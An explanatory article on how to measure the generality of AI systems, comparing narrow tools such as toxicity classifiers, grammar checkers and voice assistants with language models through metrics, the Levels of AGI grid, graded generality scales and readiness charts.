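# How to measure the generality of AI systems when specialised tools are compared with general ones

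## Narrow tools, general systems and what is being compared

The generality of an AI system is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a stated standard of performance. Performance is how well a system does on one task, and researchers often measure it against that of people who do the same task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has very high performance at chess but almost no generality.

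Researchers have wanted to build general AI systems since nearly the beginning of the field. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver. It failed, as Raji, Bender and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), but it helped to establish general intelligence as a goal of AI research. Most of the AI that reached the public in the following decades was narrow. A narrow system is designed for one clearly scoped task or a small set of them, such as correcting grammar. A general system can attempt a wide range of tasks on instruction, without anyone having built it separately for each one. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the obvious example.

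Specialised tools and general systems now compete for the same jobs. The owner of an online forum can keep a specialised toxicity filter or pass the comments to a language model with a line of instructions, and either may do the job better. Comparing them on this task measures how well each performs it, but gives little evidence about how general either one is.

### How the tools work

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which will close it at the end of 2026. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The website's staff choose a threshold, say 0.8, and the site sends comments that score higher to a moderator, hides them, or returns them to the writer with a warning. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable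 one that is likely to drive somebody out of the discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for six related attributes, including insult, threat and profanity.

The number comes from a neural network described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). Lees, Sorensen and colleagues first trained it to restore missing stretches of text, using web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments. They then trained it on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The labels determine the task, so a website can choose only the attribute and the threshold.

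Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a programmer on GitHub, describes a Perspective score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real forum resembles. A toxicity score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic.

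A grammar checker takes a sentence and proposes edits. Researchers call the task grammatical error correction, although the systems also correct spelling and word choice, as Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grammatical Error Correction*. One openly documented example is GECToR, from the writing-software company Grammarly. Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020), in *GECToR*, trained a network to attach one of 5,000 tags to every word: keep it, delete it, add a certain word after it, replace it with a certain word, or change its form (plural to singular, *go* to *goes*). The first pass turns "A ten years old boy go school" into "A ten-years old boy goes school", the second produces "A ten-year-old boy goes to school", and the third adds the full stop. The system needs several passes because each word can take only one tag at a time and some corrections depend on others.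 According to Grammarly's *Innovating the Basics* (2022), the commercial product combined a tagger of this type with a network that rewrites whole sentences and with rules that linguists maintained by hand.

Older voice assistants work as a chain of components. Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter* describes this chain for Alexa, the assistant in the company's Echo speakers. A network on the device detects the wake word, and software in Amazon's data centres turns the speech that follows into text. Another component converts the text into a structured request, which goes to one of more than 30,000 "skills", small programs by Amazon and outside developers. Alexa then replies in a synthetic voice.

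The software matches the user's words to a known request when it converts them into a structured request. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) describe this step in *Snips Voice Platform*, for a rival assistant that ran without an internet connection. A lighting skill has a short list of known requests, or intents, such as SwitchLightOn. When somebody asks for light in the kitchen, the software picks that intent, fills the room slot with "kitchen", and turns on the lamp. Each step depends on the one before, so a misrecognised word can trigger the wrong action.

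Amazon's chief technology officer recalls in *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (All Things Distributed, 2025) that developers kept long lists of expected phrases, while users had to remember a set formula for calling each skill. The older Alexa is hard to classify because it had thirty thousand skills, but a developer built each one separately and the assistant could do little outside them. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a grid of performance and generality for AI systems, classes it as narrow, at the same performance level as toxicity detectors and one level below grammar checkers. That seems right, if only because the number of skills reflected how much work developers had done.

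A user gives a large language model a task by writing an instruction and adding the material to work on, and the model returns text. The model can stand in for Perspective if the user asks it to rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Without retraining, the same model can also attempt to correct the sentence about the ten-year-old or turn "it's dark in the kitchen" into a command for a lamp. Practitioners call this few-shot use when the user includes a few worked examples, and zero-shot use when the user includes none.

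A narrow tool may nevertheless be built on a language model. Grammarly's *One Model to Rule Them All* (2025) describes how engineers turned Llama, Meta's language model, into a compact spelling and grammar corrector that runs on a laptop. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task, and its job is as narrow as GECToR's. Amazon moved the other way with its newer Alexa+, which routes requests to language models, including Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. A claim that "Alexa" or "Grammarly" beat a language model, or lost to one, therefore means little unless we know which version was tested.

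### Benchmarks and scores

A test item is one case that a system must respond to, such as a comment, a faulty sentence or a recording, together with the answer that counts as right. For Raji and colleagues, a task is a problem as represented in a particular dataset, and a metric condenses the results into a single number. They call the dataset and metric together a benchmark once a community of researchers has adopted them for comparing methods.

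Take 100 comments, 20 of which human annotators have labelled toxic. With the threshold at 0.8, a classifier flags 16 comments, and 12 of those are toxic. It has missed 8 toxic comments, flagged 4 harmless ones and left the other 76 harmless ones alone. Accuracy is the share of all items it got right, (12 + 76)/100, or 88%. Precision is the share of its flags that were correct, 12/16, or 75%. Recall is the share of the toxic comments that it found, 12/20, or 60%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

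$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

If the site lowers the threshold to 0.5, the same classifier might flag 30 comments, 18 of them toxic. The last column below is for a program that flags nothing.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| Toxic comments among them | 12 | 18 | 0 |
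| Accuracy | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% | undefined |
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0 |

The useless program reaches 80% accuracy because most comments are harmless. The 0.8 threshold has higher accuracy than the 0.5 threshold, but a lower F1. Neither metric is wrong, but site owners who worry about missing abuse will care most about recall, while those who worry about silencing people will care most about precision.

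Grammar checkers are scored by counting edits. Omelianchuk and colleagues tested GECToR on CoNLL-2014, a benchmark of learners' essays, and initially measured a precision of 66.7% and a recall of 49.9%. They then biased the network towards leaving words unchanged. Precision rose to 77.5% and recall fell to 40.2%, which counted as an improvement because their main metric, F0.5, gives precision more weight than F1 does. The answer key is also less reliable for edits than for flags. "I like kiss you" can become "I like kissing you" or "I like to kiss you", and Bryant and colleagues note that few datasets provide more than one correction, so the scores often understate how good the systems are.

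Coucke and colleagues judge a voice assistant by whether it gets the intent and the slots right, so a misheard word that changes neither does not lower its score.

### Three separate questions

People comparing a specialised tool with a general system tend to ask three questions at once: which does the tool's own task better, how each compares with people who do that task, and on how many kinds of task each reaches a set standard. The invented figures below show how much the answers can differ. Scores are out of 100. The standard for each task is the median score in the human reference group, the people whose results on the same tasks define each level or percentile.

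| Task | Toxicity classifier | Language model | Median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging toxic comments | 82 | 76 | 74 |
| Correcting a learner's essay | no output | 71 | 68 |
| Answering a customer's complaint | no output | 80 | 75 |
| Turning a typed request into a device command | no output | 66 | 70 |
| Tasks at or above the median | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |

The classifier is better than the language model at flagging comments, scoring 82 to 76, but it is much less general: it matches the median person on one of the four tasks, while the language model does so on three. If the median person scored 85 at flagging comments instead of 74, the classifier would still lead the language model on that task, but neither would reach the standard. Their totals would drop to none and two, although neither system had changed.

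Some writers would not require a standard of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were artificial general intelligence, since they could attempt so many tasks, in several languages, from few examples or none. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is crucial but reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough. Their position is better for measurement, because without a standard, a program that returned random words to every request would count as perfectly general.

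The count also depends on the list of tasks. Perspective returns seven scores, including toxicity, insult and threat, and can be credited with seven tasks if each score is counted separately. If the list contains little else, Perspective will look very general. Raji and colleagues make a similar objection to every benchmark that claims to test general ability. They argue that its tasks tend to be whatever its makers had available, and that no finite dataset can represent everything. The objection is hard to avoid, but it weakens a modest claim ("three of these four tasks") less than a claim about general ability.

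### Who needs the answers, and the order of the work

Benchmarks began as an aid to buyers. Raji and colleagues report that in the 1960s organisations ran the same program on several computers to decide which to buy. A buyer today still mainly wants to know which system does one job better on material like their own. On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running discussion sites, users who were losing Jigsaw's tool Perspective discussed switching to general language models. Jigsaw expected this, and explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a standalone tool. A forum moderator choosing a replacement has little interest in whether it can also draft a contract.

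Regulators care about breadth. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of "general-purpose" models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set technical criteria for the category, including an indicative amount of computation. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model can meet the indicative criterion and still fall outside the category if it only transcribes speech or enlarges images. A model that doesn't meet the criterion can still be included if it competently performs a broad range of tasks, so someone has to decide what counts as broad.

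People who track the progress of AI want to know how broad a system's abilities are and how they compare with people's, and Morris and colleagues designed their grid to record both. Evaluators have to serve several kinds of reader. NIST, the US standards institute, addresses its report on benchmark statistics to evaluators, practitioners, buyers and developers.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. Researchers at Princeton University summarise the guide's stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Measuring generality needs more stages, because it also requires a scale for breadth and a group of people to compare with. The early choices should be made before anyone has seen a score, because a person who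 already knew the figures in the table of four tasks could make either system look better by adding or dropping a row.

1. **Scale.** Decide what the levels of performance mean and how breadth will enter the result.
2. **Tasks.** Choose the task set, meaning the collection of tasks over which to judge generality, and give each task a weight.
3. **Reference and conditions.** Choose the human reference group, then fix the classifier's threshold, the language model's instructions and examples, and the tools and time that people and systems may use.
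4. **Test.** Run every system on every task, including the tasks on which a narrow tool will produce nothing, and keep the results item by item.
5. **Calculation.** Set out each system's capability profile, which lists its results task by task before any averaging, and calculate the measure of breadth from it.
6. **Reading.** State which of the three questions the numbers answer, and for which versions of the systems.

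## The two-axis scale of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the grid mentioned above in November 2023. It is the best-known scale that covers both a grammar checker and a chatbot, and people usually call it *Levels of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the paper's introduction loosely describes as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

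Morris and her co-authors reviewed nine definitions of AGI and found that people use the term for very different things. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mainly require breadth. Morris and her co-authors borrowed an idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars and graded systems separately on performance and generality. This let them place the rival definitions on different rows of one grid rather than choose between them. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 for general systems, OpenAI's at Level 4, and many of the others closest to Level 2.

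### The levels and the 2023 placements

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Toxicity detectors such as Jigsaw's; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; leading language models on some tasks | None yet |
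| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

In a later version of the paper, Level 4 has the name "Exceptional" and the same threshold.

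To be placed in the general column, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones (roughly, those that involve thinking about one's own thinking), such as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues accept that handling physical objects would make a system more general, but they don't require it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that two columns make generality a yes-or-no property.

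The chess programs show most clearly that the rows measure performance. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, and Stockfish, a modern chess engine, do the same job, so only their performance places them in different rows. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is in the same row as Deep Blue. AlphaFold is in the top row because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's leading scientists do.

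Level 0 is odd because it is for systems that aren't AI, however well they perform. It includes calculator software, even though a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and is Musser's example, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, is also at Level 0 because people do the work, although it can take on almost anything.

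Language models appear twice in the grid. Morris and colleagues judged that, as of September 2023, the leading models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore put the chatbots at Level 1 in the general column, and put language models at Level 2 in the narrow column for those few tasks only. This double entry is easy to misread, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only that the grid places current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI, omitting the Level 1 entry in the general column. The label "Emerging AGI" probably adds to the confusion, since many readers will think of a much stronger system than the ChatGPT of 2023.

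### How a system earns a level

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. An evaluator rating a system's written English would compare it only with adults who can read and write English. This makes the levels harder to reach than if the comparison were with all adults. Most adults can't play Go, so a weak club player is well above the median adult but may be below the median Go player.

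For some tasks it is hard to say who counts as skilled. Professional moderators can recognise a toxic comment, but arguably so can almost anyone. Comparing Grammarly with professional editors would set a much higher bar than comparing it with literate adults in general. The paper doesn't specify a reference group for Grammarly or for toxicity detectors. The group also changes from "an unskilled human" at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, so a system moves from Level 1 to Level 2 by outperforming half of a different group of people.

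To earn a performance level, a narrow system must meet that level's standard only on its own task, while a general system must meet it on "most" cognitive tasks. A general system rated Competent must therefore at least match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman at some of them without earning a higher rating.

Ratings are also meant to reflect what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues argue that a test based on something like the number of jobs replaced would mix up ability with law, public acceptance and ethical objections. A company might keep a very capable system off the market for any of those reasons. It is therefore enough to show that the system can do the tasks.

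But they found the principle of rating potential hard to apply to one of their own examples. They rated DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, as Expert because its images were better than most people could draw. They didn't rate it Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and wrote illegible text. They concede that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best results. Skilled prompt writers even sold theirs on a marketplace. They take this as a reason to design benchmarks that approximate performance in deployment rather than under ideal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with rating potential.

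The difference between potential and ordinary use matters when comparing a specialised tool with a language model. A grammar checker needs no instructions, so an ordinary user gets nearly everything it can do. A language model's corrections may depend on how the user words the request. The language model will therefore tend to compare better with the grammar checker in tests of potential than in tests of ordinary use.

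Morris and colleagues call their 2023 placements approximations, based on descriptions in the literature or on experience of using the systems, and add that unambiguous ratings would need a standard benchmark. The placements didn't come from a test of either kind, so the entries for toxicity detectors, smart speakers and Grammarly aren't based on measured percentiles. The scores that developers publish can't supply those percentiles by themselves. GECToR's precision on learners' essays, for instance, doesn't show how many skilled adults would have done better on the same essays. Grammarly's rating as better than nine in ten skilled writers is an informed guess, and so is its position one row above Jigsaw's classifier.

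### Which tasks, and how many of them

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they don't specify which tasks make up the task set, what share of them a system must master, or whether some tasks are compulsory. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that they also don't specify how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill levels. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

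*Levels of AGI* outlines a benchmark that would cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the ability to learn new skills. It puts particular weight on metacognition, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. A general system has to learn, know when to ask for help, and model what the people it deals with are thinking. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if this makes scoring harder. Some should be open-ended or interactive, and these may need human judgement.

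"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. It gives the example of a self-driving car. Comparing the car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because that isn't the driver it would replace. The same argument applies to writing, since many of the people Grammarly might be compared with already use a spelling checker.

Finally, they want the benchmark to keep growing. No fixed list can be complete, so testers should be able to add tasks and should look for things that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes most of the benchmark, including the additions, earns the level "for practical purposes".

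Much here depends on what "most" means. At one point Morris and her co-authors write "the majority" of the benchmark. A few sentences later they decline to set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to adopt.

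The choice can easily decide the rating. Let *n* be the number of tasks, all with equal weight, *p*ᵢ the system's percentile among skilled adults on task *i*, and *t* the threshold of a level (50, 90 or 99). If "most" means at least a share *q* of the tasks, the system reaches the level when

$$\frac{\text{number of tasks with } p_i \ge t}{n} \ge q$$

The paper doesn't give this formula, but its rule amounts to the same thing. Suppose a general system takes ten tests, does at least as well as an unskilled person on all of them, and reaches these invented percentiles: 99, 95, 92, 88, 76, 64, 55, 41, 30 and 22. It is at or above the median on seven.

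| Meaning of "most" | Tasks needed | Percentile on the deciding task | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 of 10 | 64 | Competent |
| At least 70% | 7 of 10 | 55 | Competent |
| At least 80% | 8 of 10 | 41 | Emerging |
| At least 90% | 9 of 10 | 30 | Emerging |

The same results make the system Competent if "most" means over half of the tasks, but only Emerging if it means 90% of them. Its three scores above 90 don't affect its level in any row. Under the 90% rule, the system would still be Emerging even if its developers raised all seven of its good scores to 99. To become Competent, it would have to reach the median on two of its three weak tasks.

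Adding tasks to the benchmark can also lower a system's rating, even if the system hasn't changed. If testers add four tasks on which the system falls below the median, it now passes seven of fourteen. That is no longer more than half, so it drops to Emerging even under the lenient rule. The lower rating may be fair, because the new tasks may have exposed real gaps. But two ratings are comparable only if they come from the same version of the task set.

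*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits several definitions of AGI and gives the two-axis grid high marks for treating generality as a separate axis. It gives only partial marks for the human percentiles, because how they map onto levels needs further specification, and for revisability, because there is no set procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks. It also notes that benchmark choice and system certification remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the framework and also builds some of the models concerned.

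### Why a narrow tool needs a higher level for the same use

Morris and colleagues add a second table on autonomy, meaning how much of the work people hand over to AI. For each degree of autonomy, they estimate which levels of AI system make it possible and which make it likely that people will successfully use AI that way.

| Autonomy | Division of work | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
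| 0: No AI | A person does everything | – | – |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task, AI automates routine parts | Possible at Emerging, likely at Competent | – |
| 2: Consultant | AI takes a substantial role when a person asks | Possible at Competent, likely at Expert | Likely at Emerging |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Likely at Expert | Possible at Emerging, likely at Competent |
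| 4: Expert | AI leads, a person guides it or does parts of the job | Possible at Virtuoso | Likely at Expert |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | – | Likely at Virtuoso or Superhuman |

"Levels of AGI" gives revising a text with a grammar checker as an example of AI as a tool, and asking a language model to summarise a set of documents as an example of AI as a consultant. A narrow system will probably have to reach the Expert level to act as a consultant, two levels above the Emerging level that would be enough for a general system.

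Their explanation is that general systems perform unevenly across tasks. A Level 1 general system is likely to perform at Level 2, or perhaps Level 3, on some of its tasks, and people can use it as a consultant for those. A narrow system does only one thing, so it has no other tasks on which it could perform above its rating.

This seems right, but only for the tasks that a general system is good at, as they acknowledge. A forum owner who wants toxic comments flagged gains nothing from a chatbot's skill at programming. If the chatbot flags comments no better than an unskilled person, it is a poor consultant on that job.

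Ratings from different columns can't show which system does a particular job better. In 2023 Grammarly was rated Expert and ChatGPT only Emerging, but ChatGPT's rating summarised its level over most cognitive tasks, and grammar may have been one of its strongest. To find out whether Grammarly corrected grammar better, somebody would have to give both systems the same faulty sentences.

Under the table, people can also choose to use less autonomy than a system could support. Grammarly's level would make it a likely consultant, but grammar checking appears as an example of a tool. Morris and her co-authors would often prefer lower autonomy, for safety or for teaching, and they associate risks with each increase in autonomy. People may lose a skill by relying on a tool, and may trust a consultant too much. The public may sometimes demand higher performance than the task seems to need. A fully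 self-driving car might count as Virtuoso, but Morris and her co-authors suspect that people will accept one only if it is Superhuman.

### Where the models of 2026 belong

The table's placements date from September 2023, except Gemini's, which was added in a revision after Google released the model that December. They don't show where the models people use now would fall. The dispute is over whether any system has reached the second row of the general column, Competent AGI.

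Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, two of the grid's authors, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report equates AGI with the Competent level, meaning about the human median on most cognitive tasks. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", and the November 2026 version keeps that sentence. Legg and Dafoe also worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which treats the 2023 levels as a first step and adds a protocol for measurement.

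OpenAI takes a different view. It announced the start of the "AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed in an interview with the *Financial Times*, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He thought the announcement was premature, doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

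AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. It collects Astra's results, some of which are very strong. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which a system must work out the goal and the rules for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This comparison with the median person is close to what the grid requires, and the puzzles test the learning of new skills, which Morris and her co-authors consider essential, but they cover only one kind of task. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is a raw score, and nobody can convert it to a performance level on the grid without knowing how skilled adults do on the same test.

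In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd applied the grid to the models of spring 2026. He concluded that they were still Emerging, and noted that a 2025 update of the paper had kept that rating. He thought they were expert at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers and at programming jobs of several hours, but worse than almost all humans at running projects that last more than a couple of days, finding their way around visually, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from long experience. These weaknesses are the right kind of evidence, since a system that can't do a few ordinary tasks can be denied a level. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles, which came out months later, weaken his points about navigation and learning, but not the one about dealing with cheats.

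The word "competent" also causes confusion. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says Astra has reached "competent AGI", but on the consultancy's own four-stage scale. A system at the first stage of that scale works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which would be closer to a narrow system on the DeepMind grid.

A paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, shows what measured placements might look like. They took two Google models and two tests for which human results exist: AIME, a selective American mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For each test they calculated how many standard deviations the model was above or below the human average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the results correspond roughly to these percentiles:

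| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 (about 98th percentile) | −1.02 (about 15th percentile) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 (about 99th percentile) | +0.47 (about 68th percentile) |

If these two tests were the whole task set and a system had to pass both, Gemini 3 Pro would reach Competent and Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall short, almost entirely because of the difference in their puzzle scores. Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few for a rating. The "68th percentile" and "99th percentile" also refer to different kinds of groups, because the human mathematics scores come from strong competitors, whom they treat as experts, while the human puzzle scores are based on a more ordinary average.

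## Scales that grade breadth in steps

A grid with only two columns puts both a Go program and a self-driving car in the narrow column, although the car has to deal with far more kinds of situation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can reasonably forecast a system's impact without knowing how narrow or general it is. Starting from the grid of Morris and colleagues, they divide generality into five levels above zero.

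| Level | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.0: Null | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one specific task, without carrying the skill over to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Work in different domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
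| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Work in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5: Fully general | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated only these four systems, none of them recent, so the blanks at G.4 and G.5 are not evidence about 2026 models.

Specialised tools can't get a higher grade on this scale by splitting one job into many. Perspective's seven scores share a structure and a type of objective, so together they would qualify for G.2 at most. A grammar checker that also corrects spelling and word choice would probably be at the same level.

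The older Alexa is harder to place, because the definitions don't specify how different two domains must be. It could play music, control lamps and answer factual questions. On a generous reading, those are several domains, which would put it at G.3 with ChatGPT-3.5. A stricter reader would say that it mostly matched requests to known commands, and would put it at G.2. Driving raises the same difficulty. It combines vision, prediction and planning, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as one domain.

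The scale also has no standard of performance. Its lower levels require mastery and its higher levels require successful operation, but it provides no test for either. A grammar checker that introduces as many mistakes as it removes fits neither G.0, because it can do something, nor G.1, because it hasn't mastered its task.

G.3 covers a very wide range of systems, too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade a system's autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on all three, but the two tie on generality. The Waymo car is more autonomous than either but less general, so a system that needs little supervision isn't necessarily broad.

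### Readiness charts

Robot vacuum cleaners have been in ordinary homes for years. A robot that tidies objects away, cleans vertical surfaces and works around people and pets is much harder to build. Whether cleaning robots are ready for use therefore depends on how broad their task is. In *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) charted this relationship for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

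The vertical axis is the technology readiness level, a nine-step scale of maturity that NASA introduced for space projects. Levels 1 to 4 cover laboratory work, from observing a basic principle to showing that the components work together. At levels 5 and 6, developers test the technology in near-real conditions. At level 7 a prototype works in its real setting, at level 8 the finished system passes its tests, and at level 9 it has worked successfully in actual use.

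The horizontal axis consists of layers of breadth, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define separately for each technology. Every layer includes all the situations of the layer before it and adds more. Without this rule, a wide area could look finished because developers had covered it with many narrow, unconnected products.

A technology gets one readiness rating per layer, so it has a curve instead of a point. If *r*ₖ is the highest readiness that anyone has reached on layer *k*, then

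$$r_1 \ge r_2 \ge r_3 \ge \dots$$

because a system that can handle layer 3 can also handle layers 1 and 2. The curve may stay level or fall, but it can't rise. Only the ratings themselves carry information. Both axes are rankings, and the lines between the points are there for the eye.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated the best research team or company as of 2020, reasoning that competitors copy digital technology quickly. They started from the scientific literature and products on the market, then asked a panel of specialists to check the ratings. They gave a range where the evidence conflicted or the specialists disagreed.

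### The virtual assistant chart of 2022

Their chart for virtual assistants has three layers.

| Layer | What the assistant must handle | Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written requests in one domain, with expected keywords and stored answers | 9 | Ticket-buying assistants, chatbots for questions about the coronavirus |
| 2 | Spoken or written requests in unrestricted language, over many domains, with answers that the system constructs | 7 to 9 | Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Cortana |
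| 3 | Conversation on any topic, with a model of the user, learning of routines and anticipation of needs | 1 to 3 | Research only |

Layer 2 got a range partly because the companies kept launching and testing new features. Their assistants were on sale but didn't yet make decisions and fully support users as the marketing suggested. For layer 3, an assistant would also have to understand irony, emotion and meaningful pauses.

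Readiness falls steeply from at least 7 at layer 2 to at most 3 at layer 3. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues read a steep fall as a sign that progress needs fundamental research, not just more engineering of the existing kind. Their chart for expert systems, programs that reason from stored rules, has a similar drop. Readiness is 9 for narrow and fixed knowledge, between 5 and 9 for narrow knowledge that changes, and 1 for broad knowledge with common sense.

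A flat curve at medium readiness suggests that the basic ideas already work across the whole range. Safety, usability or public expectations may then be keeping the technology off the market. The paper counts self-driving cars among the flatter curves. It presents this interpretation of flat curves as a rule of thumb that may not fit every case.

The curve's shape also depends on where the chart's makers draw the layers. Layer 3 for assistants combines open conversation with remembering a user's habits and acting unprompted, so a chatbot that discusses any subject but always waits for a question meets only part of it. If open conversation had its own layer, the steep drop would probably become two smaller ones. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that finer layers can flatten a curve, but they also see a practical use for them. The vacuum cleaner was a small intermediate step, and it created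 an industry that could fund the next step.

The rating for layer 3 is out of date. It predates ChatGPT, and assistants that converse about almost anything are now ordinary products, though this doesn't show that they can anticipate a user's needs. There was a similar earlier change in layer 2 assistants, which the report estimates were at readiness 1 to 3 in the 1990s, 3 to 7 in the 2000s, and 7 to 9 in the decade after Siri's launch. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think it is sounder to forecast by comparing whole curves from different years than by following a single point.

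A chart of this type could also cover moderation, although the original work doesn't include one. Suppose it had three layers: scoring English comments against one fixed definition of toxicity, scoring several attributes in many languages, and applying whatever rules a forum has written for itself. A classifier such as Perspective could be at readiness 9 on the first two layers but couldn't attempt the third, because its training labels determine its task. A language model can at least attempt all three. Unlike a label of "narrow" or "general", the chart would show a buyer on which layers the two products compete.

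A readiness level doesn't show which of two systems flags comments better. Readiness 9 means that a system works in actual use, and a mediocre product can meet that condition. Layers of generality also aren't comparable across technologies, so layer 3 for assistants has no fixed relation to layer 3 for expert systems.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues discuss using benchmark scores to set the readiness levels, and their example shows how performance and breadth can be confused. A face recognition system scores 70%, which is good enough for some uses, but most of its errors are on noisy pictures. It could be rated fairly ready on the layer that includes noisy pictures, or very ready on a lower layer that leaves them out. The researchers suggest requiring a much higher score, such as 99%, before assigning a level. Recording the result for each item would also help, since an evaluator could then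 see where the errors are.

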